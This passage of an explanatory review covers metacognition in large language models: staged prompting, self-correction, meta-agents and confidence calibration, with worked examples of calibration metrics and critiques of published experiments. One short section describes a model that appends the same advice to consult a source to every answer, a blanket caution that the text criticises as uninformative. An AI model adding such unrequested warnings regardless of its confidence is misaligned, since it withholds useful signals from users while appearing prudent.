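# Metacognitive Techniques for Large Language Models: Staged Prompting, Error Analysis, Meta-Agents and Confidence Calibration

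## What metacognition means for a language model

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. For example, a student may notice that she hasn't understood a chapter (monitoring) and read it again (regulation). Psychologists have studied metacognition in people since the 1970s. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that since about 2023 the idea has also become more common in research on large language models, which can state a false answer as fluently as a true one.

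Researchers have tried to give language models something like metacognition in four main ways. They prompt a model through stages of reflection, have it check its own output for mistakes, set one agent to supervise another, and try to match a model's stated confidence to its accuracy. Liu and colleagues illustrate the practical benefit researchers hope for with a medical system that could detect when it lacked key information about a patient and refer the case to a clinician. Today such a system might offer a confident guess instead.

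Metacognition in this sense does not require the model to be conscious. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat it as a functional capacity that shows in a system's behavior and can be measured, and they set aside the question of subjective experience.

### Two levels of thinking

According to Georghiades (2004), the psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition" in the early 1970s, modeling it on his earlier term "metamemory". In his examples, a person engages in metacognition when they notice that A is harder to learn than B, or think that they should double-check C before accepting it as fact.

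Much later work builds on a framework from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. The framework divides cognition into an object level, which performs a task such as recalling a name, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what is happening at the object level. Monitoring sends information from the object level to the meta-level and updates that model. Control sends instructions the other way, to start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Control returns nothing about the state of the object level, so it needs monitoring as a separate source of information.

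Separating monitoring from control helps locate a failure, though often less than one would like. In one experiment they describe, students studied a list at their own pace and were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49% of the items. They may have overestimated how well they knew the items, which would be a monitoring failure, or stopped studying despite their doubts, which would be a control failure. The recall score alone is not enough to tell which happened, and the same problem arises with language models.

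In *Learning, Remembering, and Understanding*, Brown, Bransford and colleagues (1982) divided metacognition differently. Writing about children, they separated knowledge about cognition (for instance, that long lists are hard to remember) from the regulation of cognition. Regulation is a cycle of planning before a task, monitoring during it, and checking or evaluating the outcome afterwards. This cycle is easy to turn into a list of instructions, and much staged prompting consists of such lists.

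They also warned that people can "know" things about their own minds that are false. Most studies that compared what children said about memory with how they performed found only a moderate relation. Because of similar worries, Nelson and Narens treated introspective reports as data to be explained, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to find out where it distorts. By that approach, a model's statement that it is unsure is of unknown reliability, and one has to check it against the model's answers.

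### What a language model does when it answers

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software can pick the most probable token every time, but more often it samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers.

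Suppose someone asks a model what year the pianist Clara Schumann gave her last public concert. The answer is 1891, but the fact is obscure enough that a model may be unsure of it. Say the model gives 1891 a probability of 50%, gives 1892 (the year she gave up her teaching post) 30%, and spreads the rest over other years. These figures are invented and treat a year as a single token. Three times in ten, the user will read "1892" in a sentence as fluent as the correct one, with nothing to show that the model gave that answer a probability of only 30%. Fluency can also mislead people about their own thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry notes that in hurried reasoning, the ease with which a response comes can create an illusion that it is correct.

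Prompting and training are two broad ways to change what the model does with such a question. Prompting changes the input text but not the model's parameters, the learned numbers that produce the probabilities. Training changes the parameters, so it can alter the response to every later prompt. Prompting is inexpensive and anyone can do it, but small changes in wording can greatly change the result.

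*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function without memory. Everything it has to go on must be in its input, so a chatbot's software resends the earlier conversation with each new message. When the user asks "Are you sure?", the model receives its previous answer as text. Processing that text may reproduce some of the earlier wavering between 1891 and 1892, but the conversation contains no record of it.

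Chain-of-thought prompting, the best-known change of prompt, has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the earlier steps, so a hard problem becomes a series of easier ones. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Wei and colleagues put worked examples with such steps into prompts in 2022, and accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 16% to 47%. Kojima and colleagues then found that adding one sentence that told the model to think step by step also helped considerably.

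Self-consistency builds on this by sampling several chains of thought for one question and taking the most common final answer, which typically added another 10 to 20 percentage points in the early experiments. The vote works well for the Clara Schumann question because the correct answer, 1891, is also the model's most probable one, so it will nearly always win with enough samples. If 1892 had been the most probable answer, voting would have produced the wrong answer more consistently. The share of samples that agree also gives a rough measure of confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that the psychologist Koriat independently proposed something similar for people, in which their sense of certainty comes from how well the candidate answers in their heads agree.

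Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so this behavior comes from the model's parameters and no longer depends on the prompt. The training commonly rewards chains that end in a correct result. The chains often contain passages in which the model goes back over a step without being instructed to. Experiments are needed to establish whether passages that read like checking actually function as checks.

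### Four techniques applied to one doubtful date

A staged prompt for the concert question might tell the model to restate what the user wants (the last public concert, not playing at home), give a first answer, look for reasons to doubt it, settle on a final answer and rate its confidence. According to Steyvers and Peters, this could help because human confidence is usually thought to rest on a separate, second-order evaluation of one's first response, which language models may not make unless prompted. Doubting and rating the answer are monitoring, and revising it is control. But whoever wrote the prompt has some of the control, because the steps come in the same order however doubtful the first answer is.

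In introspective error analysis, the model examines an answer it has already given. If it answered "1892", it might write that this is the year Schumann stopped teaching, that it has probably mixed up the two events, and that the concert took place in 1891. That would be monitoring followed by control. The source of the correction is doubtful, because in intrinsic self-correction the model has no search tool, correct label or other outside feedback. It is checking an unreliable memory against that same memory, so it could just as easily change a correct answer of 1891 to a wrong one.

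A meta-agent plans, monitors or directs the work of another component that solves the task. It might detect that two runs of the solver gave different years, start a search for a biography, and end the job once the sources agree. Of the four techniques, it looks most like Nelson and Narens's diagram and has the widest range of control. But the phrase "one's own thinking" fits it only loosely, since the supervisor and the solver may be different models. Van Duijn and colleagues accept this looser use because they think metacognition may arise at the level of a whole system. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement in which the attempts at a solution form the object level, and the model's self-assessments and a learned rule for what to do next form the meta-level.

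Confidence calibration, by contrast, involves only monitoring. The model answers "1892" and adds that it is 30% confident, and answers with that label should be right 30% of the time. The label informs the user but does not correct a wrong date. Control requires a rule for acting on the confidence level, such as searching whenever it falls below 70%, or abstaining, which means declining to answer because the answer would probably be wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate monitoring without control with a self-driving car in which one subsystem reports errors but cannot change how the car drives. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* treats monitoring as useful only when it is coupled to control. That seems too strong when a person reads the confidence level, since the person can look up the date.

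The opposite case, control without monitoring, is easier to miss. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, describes it as a blanket policy that treats correct and incorrect outputs alike. A model that ends every answer with advice to consult a reliable source is an example. The advice looks prudent, but it doesn't help the user judge whether 1892 is more doubtful than any other date the model has given.

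### A loosely used word

Much of the literature uses the word more loosely than this. Liu and colleagues find no clear or agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and report that authors often use the term for plain reflection on an output followed by revision. As early as 1982, Brown and colleagues noted that reviewers of reading research had begun to call any strategic action metacognitive, including actions previously just called strategies, such as changing one's reading speed to suit one's purpose.

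Some of the definitions that Liu and colleagues collect differ widely. Lu and colleagues define "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Fleig-Goldstein defines "meta-reflection" as the capacity to maintain performance by changing strategy when a task's constraints change, and he requires observable evidence of the change. Bilal and colleagues use "metathinking" to mean self-reflection, assessment and control of thinking together.

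A model with a strong internal leaning towards 1892 would have metacognitive confidence in Lu's sense, even though it is wrong and does nothing about it. For Fleig-Goldstein, the leaning alone would not be evidence of metacognition. The model would have to visibly change its approach, perhaps by working from the dates of other events in Schumann's life once it could no longer use a search tool. Two papers could therefore both report improved metacognition without sharing a single measurement. Liu and colleagues' survey covers all these uses, so the label on a method is a poor guide to what its experiments tested.

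### Better answers, better detection, access to internal states

An experiment may support any of three claims: that the output improved, that the model became better at detecting its errors, or that the model has access to its own internal states. Researchers can mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another, because a single success, such as a model reconsidering and correcting a date, can seem to illustrate all three.

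If a model correctly answers 60 of a hundred questions like the one about Schumann with a plain prompt and 70 with a staged one, it may have recognised and corrected ten of its mistakes. But the gain could also come from the extra text that the staged prompt makes it write before answering, since chain-of-thought prompting showed that extra written steps help in their own right. Self-consistency also raises accuracy without the model judging any of its answers, by counting votes among them.

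Showing that a model has become better at detecting its errors requires comparing its judgement of each answer with whether that answer was correct. The comparison has to count how many right answers the model doubted as well as how many wrong ones, because a model that doubts everything will flag every error without telling right answers from wrong. Detection can improve even when accuracy stays the same or falls. Cacioli argues that a model which produces fewer correct answers but flags its errors accurately is often the more useful system.

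The claim that a model has access to its internal states is stronger still. A model might rate its answer at 30% because it detected the competition between two years in its own processing, or because language models often get the dates of nineteenth-century concerts wrong, which a well-read observer could also know. Only the first would be privileged access, which means learning something about oneself from internal states that an outsider could not infer as well from behaviour. Testing for it requires comparing the model with such an outsider, and van Duijn and colleagues judge the results so far to be mixed.

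Liu and colleagues report that some researchers consider apparent metacognition in language models only a by-product of copying patterns in the training data. This objection weakens the claim of access much more than the claim about detection. If a model's expressions of doubt mainly accompany its wrong answers, they are useful to the reader, even if the model learned them by imitating people.

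## Measuring how well a model knows when it is wrong

The usual measures of a model's self-monitoring produce a single number from its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. Because they calculate that number in different ways, they can rank the same two models in opposite orders, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% to 70 answers, of which 63 are right, and 60% to the other 30, of which only 7 are right. A user with time to look up 30 answers would much prefer model B. Checking its 60% answers would reveal 23 of its 30 mistakes, whereas checking 30 of model A's answers would reveal 9 on average.

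### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), then find the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

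Model A has a perfect ECE of 0, even though it is less useful than model B, because all its answers fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 70%. Model B's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 5 points on 70 answers (95% against 90%) and by about 37 points on the other 30 (60% against 23%). Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.367, or about 0.145.

ECE measures only calibration. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero but scores right and wrong answers identically. ECE also depends on the number of bins, so a small difference between two papers may mean very little. In Dai's *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice exam differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins because the model's stated confidence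 clustered at a few values, such as 95 and 100.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It needs no bins, and lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. Because the difference is squared, a model gets its best score on average by stating its true chance of being right. Model A scores 0.21 and model B about 0.16, so B does better on this measure.

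Splitting the score into three parts shows why: it equals uncertainty plus a penalty for miscalibration minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, and for both models it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The miscalibration penalty is 0 for A and 0.042 for B. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level lies from the overall accuracy. It is 0 for A, whose answers all share one level, and 0.093 for B. Resolution therefore improves B's score by more than twice as much as miscalibration worsens it.

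Miscalibration is also easier to repair. Anyone with a record of B's past answers could replace "95%" with 90% and "60%" with 23%, which would reduce B's ECE to zero. Relabelling would not help A, because its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.145 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Model B, relabelled | 0 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

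The Brier score is a flawed measure of self-monitoring because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says 95% scores about 0.05. That is far better than B's score, even though the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the calibration part of the Brier score separately, in place of ECE.

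AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Every pair from model A is a tie, so A scores 0.5. Model B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,449 of them, ties in 602 and has the lower confidence in 49, so B scores (1,449 + 301) / 2,100, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so B would score the same if its levels were 3% and 2% instead of 95% and 60%. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the stated percentages are accurate.

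Real data show a contrast similar to the one between A and B. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the confidence that small Qwen2.5 models stated with the agreement among ten sampled answers, using the same 842 questions for both. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147) and half the resolution. After adjustment, stated confidence mostly stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, much as A's confidence does.

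AUROC also needs enough wrong answers to be reliable, and strong models increasingly give too few. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives AUROC values for four GPT models on 108 medical questions but none for a fifth, GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.79, below the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's 0.87, but their accuracies of 96% and 94% imply only four and six wrong answers, so one different answer could have changed the order.

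### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

A model can get a higher AUROC just by working on an easier task. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains this with the extreme case of someone who guesses blindly between two options. Half the answers will be right, but only by luck, so self-knowledge can't identify which ones. With more information, both the answers and the confidence can improve. Fleming and Lau therefore distinguish sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what performance on the task allows.

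The standard way to measure efficiency comes from signal detection theory and starts with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures performance on a task with two possible answers. Suppose a model has to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review leaves an impression on a scale from negative to positive, with some random noise. The impressions from positive reviews form one bell curve and those from negative reviews another, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations.

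To estimate d′, one takes the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive and the share of negative reviews that it wrongly calls positive, converts each to a position on the normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first. Shares of 84% and 16% correspond to about +1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. Unlike accuracy, d′ is in principle unaffected by a general tendency to favor one answer.

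In signal detection theory, an ideal observer answers according to which side of a cut-off the impression falls on, and is more confident the further it falls from the cut-off. For any given d′, the theory predicts how well this observer's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which the ideal observer's confidence would separate them as well as the model's ratings do. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the available evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. The M-ratio can exceed 1 if the rating draws on information that the answer did not.

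Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model did at least 10,000 trials per task. Five of the nine results show what the M-ratio adds:

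| Model | Task | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Medium | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

GPT-5's AUROC is much lower when it tells speech from writing, but its M-ratio hardly changes, which suggests that it had less evidence to work with on this task, not that it monitored itself worse. In the last two rows, DeepSeek has the higher AUROC and Mistral the higher M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean chose that pair, which compares different models on different tasks, to show that the two measures can disagree. When the models did the same task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly led to the same conclusions, so M-ratio's correction matters most for comparisons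 between tasks of unequal difficulty. A user deciding which answers to double-check still needs AUROC, because it measures how well the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, however hard the task.

The M-ratio has its own faults. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from people. Easier tasks greatly raised AUROC and meta-d′, with effect sizes above 2, but only slightly lowered the M-ratio, with an effect size of about 0.2. However, the same person's M-ratio varied a lot from day to day, and even with 400 trials a day its test-retest reliability was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. A low M-ratio also doesn't identify its cause, because, as Fleming and Lau point out, noisy evidence and a shifting standard for what counts as "confident" would produce the same result.

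### A framework for separating metacognition from task ability

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, had earlier built a measure for language models that is closely related to the M-ratio. They made two-choice questions from eight multiple-choice datasets, on subjects from mathematics to medicine and business ethics, by pairing each correct option with each wrong one. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a preference for the first option would cancel out. They then sorted the model's confidence in its answers into a few levels.

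Wang and colleagues calculated the model's actual ability, equivalent to d′, from its answers alone. They then estimated how much ability a model with ideal metacognition would need to produce the same pattern of answers and confidence levels. "Ideal" means that accuracy rises with every step up in confidence. Their score is the required ability divided by the actual ability. A low score means a much weaker model with ideal metacognition could have produced equally informative confidence levels.

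Averaged over three methods of obtaining confidence, GPT-4 scored 0.55, GPT-3.5 scored 0.48 and LLaMA2-70B scored 0.32. These models are now old. The method mattered about as much as the model, since GPT-4 scored 0.36 when it stated its confidence and 0.72 when its confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers. The score seems to describe a model together with a method, so it is hard to discuss GPT-4's metacognition without saying how its confidence was obtained.

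The main evidence that the framework separates the two abilities is that its scores hardly changed between datasets. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation across datasets was less than 1% of the average, compared with 26% to 73% for ECE, Brier score and AUROC. This stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because treating it as support assumes that a model monitors itself equally well in medicine and in algebra, which researchers still want to find out. A score that responded to very little would also be stable. Servajean and Servajean found that Mistral-Medium's M-ratio ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 across three tasks. The 73% figure for AUROC is also odd, because values between 0.5 and 1 cannot vary that much. Either GPT-3.5 tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right on some datasets, or the calculation differed from the usual one.

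### Questions without fixed options

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reported the most striking conflict between AUROC and the M-ratio, but later withdrew the result. He put 8,000 factual questions to four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters each) at seven levels of sampling randomness, producing 224,000 answers. He measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer.

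In an early version of Cacioli's paper, Mistral-7B-Instruct had the highest AUROC (0.86) and the lowest M-ratio (0.85). Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had the lowest AUROC (0.75) and tied for the highest M-ratio (1.05). Cacioli called the two rankings fully inverted, but this was an overstatement because Llama-3-8B-Instruct came third in both.

A more serious problem was that the questions were open-ended. Calculating d′ requires two fixed options, such as "positive" and "negative", but the question about Clara Schumann's last concert has one right answer and countless wrong ones. The early version instead defined d′ as how well the log-probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Because meta-d′ came from the same log-probabilities, the ratio more or less compared a signal with itself.

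Cacioli's revision treats the M-ratio as undefined for such questions. It instead measures how much information a model's confidence carries about correctness, and this ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC. Cacioli's data therefore no longer show that the measures can disagree, although Servajean and Servajean's example does. Liu and colleagues still cite the inverted rankings in their survey, along with the advice to prefer models with a high M-ratio wherever a system relies on confidence.

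The revision also corrected the program that marked the answers. The original program accepted an answer only if its wording nearly matched one on a list, so it rejected many correct answers from the wordiest model. After the correction, the earlier finding that more accurate models had less informative confidence largely disappeared. The corrected program still makes mistakes. Human reviewers judged 18.4% of the answers it rejected to be correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Such errors are especially harmful when measuring confidence, because a confident correct answer that the program rejects will look like overconfidence.

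The better marking showed more clearly how much accuracy improves when a model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident. Llama-3-8B-Base rises from 48% to 74%, and Gemma, whose confidence was the least informative, rises from 63% to 80%. The information measure ranked all four models correctly by the size of this gain, though four models is a small sample.

Calibration is even harder to measure for longer answers. If a model writes a page about Schumann's life with one wrong date in it, marking the whole page right or wrong discards most of the useful information, and it is unclear whether a confidence of 80% refers to the page or to each claim on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that when many wordings are acceptable, no single text's probability can serve as the confidence. Grouping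 sampled answers by meaning is a start, but they regard the problem as open.

They see no such excuse for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, since most benchmarks already provide what the measures need. Yet they found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cacioli built the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery partly because there was no standard test.

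### Scoring a search for errors

A confidence score covers only part of what a model does when it examines its own work. Suppose it reviews 100 of its solutions, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. It flags 20 of the wrong ones, a detection rate of 67%, and 14 of the right ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. A user who checks all 34 flagged solutions will find errors in 59% of them.

Suppose the model detects 20 of 30 errors, and for 15 of those 20 it points to the step where the solution first went wrong (location). For 12 of those 15 it also gives the true reason (diagnosis), and for 9 of those 12 it produces a correct answer (repair). The repair rate is then 30% of all 30 errors, 45% of the 20 detected errors, or 75% of the 12 diagnosed errors. A paper could honestly report any of the three, so the denominator is worth checking.

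Scoring whether a model can locate and diagnose an error takes more work than scoring whether it can repair one, because people have to mark the first faulty step in each solution and judge whether the model's explanation is true. Locating and diagnosing errors need their own scores because a model can repair an answer without understanding what was wrong with it. On a yes-or-no question, for example, changing a wrong answer always makes it right.

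Revision can also make right answers wrong, so an evaluation has to count all four transitions: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right and wrong to wrong. If revision corrects 9 wrong answers out of 100 questions but makes 6 right answers wrong, accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. A model that corrected 3 answers and made none wrong would show the same gain but be much safer to use.

The transitions also help predict whether a technique will work on a better model. In this example, the model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils about 9% of its right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would correct 3 answers in a hundred and spoil nearly 8. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 78%, above which this kind of checking lowers accuracy. The rates may differ for a better model, so it is best to measure them again.

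### Comparing techniques at equal cost

Writing an answer, criticising it and revising it takes three calls to the model. Suppose this raises accuracy from 70% for a single answer to 73%. The single answer took only one call, so this comparison doesn't show whether the criticism helped more than another use of the extra computation would have. A self-consistency vote among three answers also takes three calls, so it is a fairer baseline. If the vote also reaches 73%, the criticism added no accuracy beyond what the extra computation would have given anyway. If the vote reaches 75%, it was a better use of the three calls.

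Counting calls is only a rough way to match the computation that two techniques use. If an answer takes 300 tokens, the criticism 500 and the revision 400, the model has written as much as four answers, and it has also had to reread its earlier text at each call. For a reasoning model, another fair comparison is a single answer with more time to think. When a larger model supervises a smaller one, a token from each takes a different amount of computation, so total price or computation is a better basis for comparison. Comparing at several budgets also helps, because each extra vote tends to add less than the one before. A technique could do worse than voting when both use the computation of three answers, but better when both use that of thirty.

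The same rule applies to measures of confidence. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, agreement among answers gave a better Brier score than stated confidence, but it required ten sampled answers per question. The extra computation may well be justified in medicine but not in a casual chat. A round of criticism that is less accurate than voting might still be better at flagging errors. One could test this by comparing its flags with the size of the majority in a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

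## Prompts that lead a model through stages of reflection

Staged prompts lead a model through fixed steps, such as answering, questioning that answer and rating its confidence. Most experiments on them have tested whether the final answers improve, and fewer have tested whether the model gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Metacognitive Prompting

An early example is Metacognitive Prompting, a five-stage prompt from Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*. One of their tasks is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one question the word is "excite", and the sentences are "Excite the neurons" and "The fireworks which opened the festivities excited anyone present". The right answer is no, because stimulating a nerve cell is different from thrilling a crowd. The prompt asks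 the question and then lists five steps:

1. Work out what the word means in each sentence.
2. Make a preliminary judgement.
3. Assess that judgement critically, and reconsider it if unsure.
4. Confirm the final answer and explain it.
5. Rate confidence from 0 to 100% and explain the rating.

At step 2, the model correctly answered that the meanings differed. On reconsidering, it interpreted both sentences as being about triggering a reaction and changed to the wrong answer. It then rated its confidence at 90%.

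The model receives all five instructions in one prompt and writes all five parts in one reply. It gets no new information between steps, and no software checks whether step 3 helped. The phrase "if unsure" gives the model some control over whether to reconsider, but asking for a critical assessment may itself make the model more likely to change its answer, whether or not the first answer was wrong.

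Wang and Zhao tested the prompt on Llama-2-13B, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now mainly of historical interest. They used 600 examples from each of ten language-understanding datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting paraphrases to labelling EU laws by subject. The main baseline was chain-of-thought prompting without worked examples. The five stages improved on its average score by a relative 4.8% to 6.4%, depending on the model, or roughly three or four percentage points.

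The staged prompt scored higher in all 40 combinations of model and dataset, so the gain is unlikely to be pure chance. Many of the gains were small, though. GPT-4's score on the word-sense task rose from 82.0% to 83.6%, which is about ten questions out of 600. Wang and Zhao also reported the best result from several rounds of experiments, which tends to make a new method look better than it is, especially if its inventors put more work into its wording than into the baselines'.

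Bai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MP*, found that a different metacognitive prompt improved performance on riddles and other lateral-thinking puzzles. With GPT-3.5, it beat chain-of-thought prompting by about 3% to 10%.

Wang and Zhao read through the mistakes that models made with their prompt and classed 68% as overthinking, in which the model complicates a simple question, and 32% as overcorrection, in which it strays too far from a sound first interpretation. Their example of overthinking is "excite", and their example of overcorrection is the word "easiness" in "The very easiness of the deed held her back" and "There was an easiness between them". In the second example too, the model began with the right answer, then abandoned it and ended up confident (85%). The distinction between the two kinds seems weak, because both replies fail in much the same way.

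It would be more useful to know how often step 3 changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse. Each reply contains both a preliminary and a final answer, so these changes should be easy to count. Without that count, one can't tell whether step 3 produced the gain in accuracy or reduced it.

### How many mistakes the confidence ratings caught

Wang and Zhao also compared the confidence ratings from step 5 with whether the answers were right. They counted a rating above 75% as high confidence and pooled the results from all models and datasets:

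| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 55.6% | 32.5% |
| Low confidence | 5.1% | 6.8% |

They believe the large share of confident right answers shows that the prompt usually reflects the model's performance accurately, although they concede that the confident mistakes leave room for improvement.

The same figures support a much less favourable reading. The models got 39.3% of the answers wrong but gave low confidence to only about 17% of those mistakes (6.8% of all answers). Their confident answers were right 63% of the time, barely more often than their answers in general (61%). If they had claimed 90% confidence every time, without monitoring anything, confident right answers would have made up an even larger share of the total (60.7%).

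The models were wrong on 57% of their low-confidence answers and 37% of their confident ones, but they expressed low confidence in only 12% of their answers. Treating confidence as simply high or low gives an AUROC of about 0.54, barely above chance. The exact ratings might separate right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, and pooling the models could hide one that did well. Wang and Zhao did not collect ratings from the same models without the other four stages, so their experiment can't show whether the reflection helped or harmed the ratings.

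### A prompt modelled on Brown's cycle

In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) object that Wang and Zhao's datasets mostly test recall and comprehension, which require little planning or regulation from a model. They built a prompt around Brown's cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluation, and tried it on tasks with more steps.

For school arithmetic problems, the prompt first has the model classify the problem and identify familiar formulas or rules. The model then outlines its steps and predicts properties of the answer, such as that it must be positive and below 100. While calculating, it should check any step that seems complex and state any change of plan. At the end, it compares the result with its prediction.

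The prediction is probably the most useful part, because it gives the model something definite to check its answer against. For example, if a problem asks how many of the 30 pupils in a class are girls, and the model predicts no more than 30 but then calculates 45, its own text contains the contradiction. But the model bases the prediction on its own reading of the problem, so a misreading could make both the prediction and the answer wrong. For some other tasks, the prompt is just three one-line instructions, so the experiments don't all test the same procedure.

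Elenjical and colleagues compared this prompt with a plain request for an answer, chain-of-thought prompting and a version of Wang and Zhao's five stages. They used two models with 8 billion parameters each. Llama-3-8B is an ordinary instruction-following model, and Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Model and task | Plain | Chain of thought | Five stages | Brown's cycle |
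|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 80.7 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 5.3 | 25.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Writing short programs (MBPP) | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 66.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 51.2 |
| Reviewing an earlier answer (CorrectBench) | 52.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
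| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| School arithmetic | 91.7 | 90.9 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | 55.5 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| Writing short programs | 74.9 | 85.3 | 73.1 | 79.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 49.9 | 50.1 | 53.0 | 50.7 |
| Reviewing an earlier answer | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

The phases lowered Llama's accuracy on school arithmetic by 11 points. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the model lost track of the problem while trying to follow the format. The five-stage prompt also lowered accuracy here, but by less.

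The paper reports a clear benefit when Llama reviews an earlier answer, with accuracy rising from 52.9% to 68.1%, but chain-of-thought prompting reached 75.0% on the same task. Also, only the prompt with Brown's phases told the model to prefer its previous answer unless another option was clearly better. If most of the previous answers were right, that instruction would raise the score without improving the model's judgement, and if most were wrong, it would lower the score.

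The phases worked better for Qwen, ranking first or second on every task. But they beat chain-of-thought prompting by less than one point on each of five tasks, and scored 6 points lower than it on writing programs. The competition scores are all surprisingly low for a reasoning model. A likely cause is the 2,048-token limit that Elenjical and colleagues set on replies, which may have cut off long reasoning before it reached an answer. If so, the highest-scoring prompt might simply be the one that made the model finish soonest.

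### Human ratings and a "threefold" improvement

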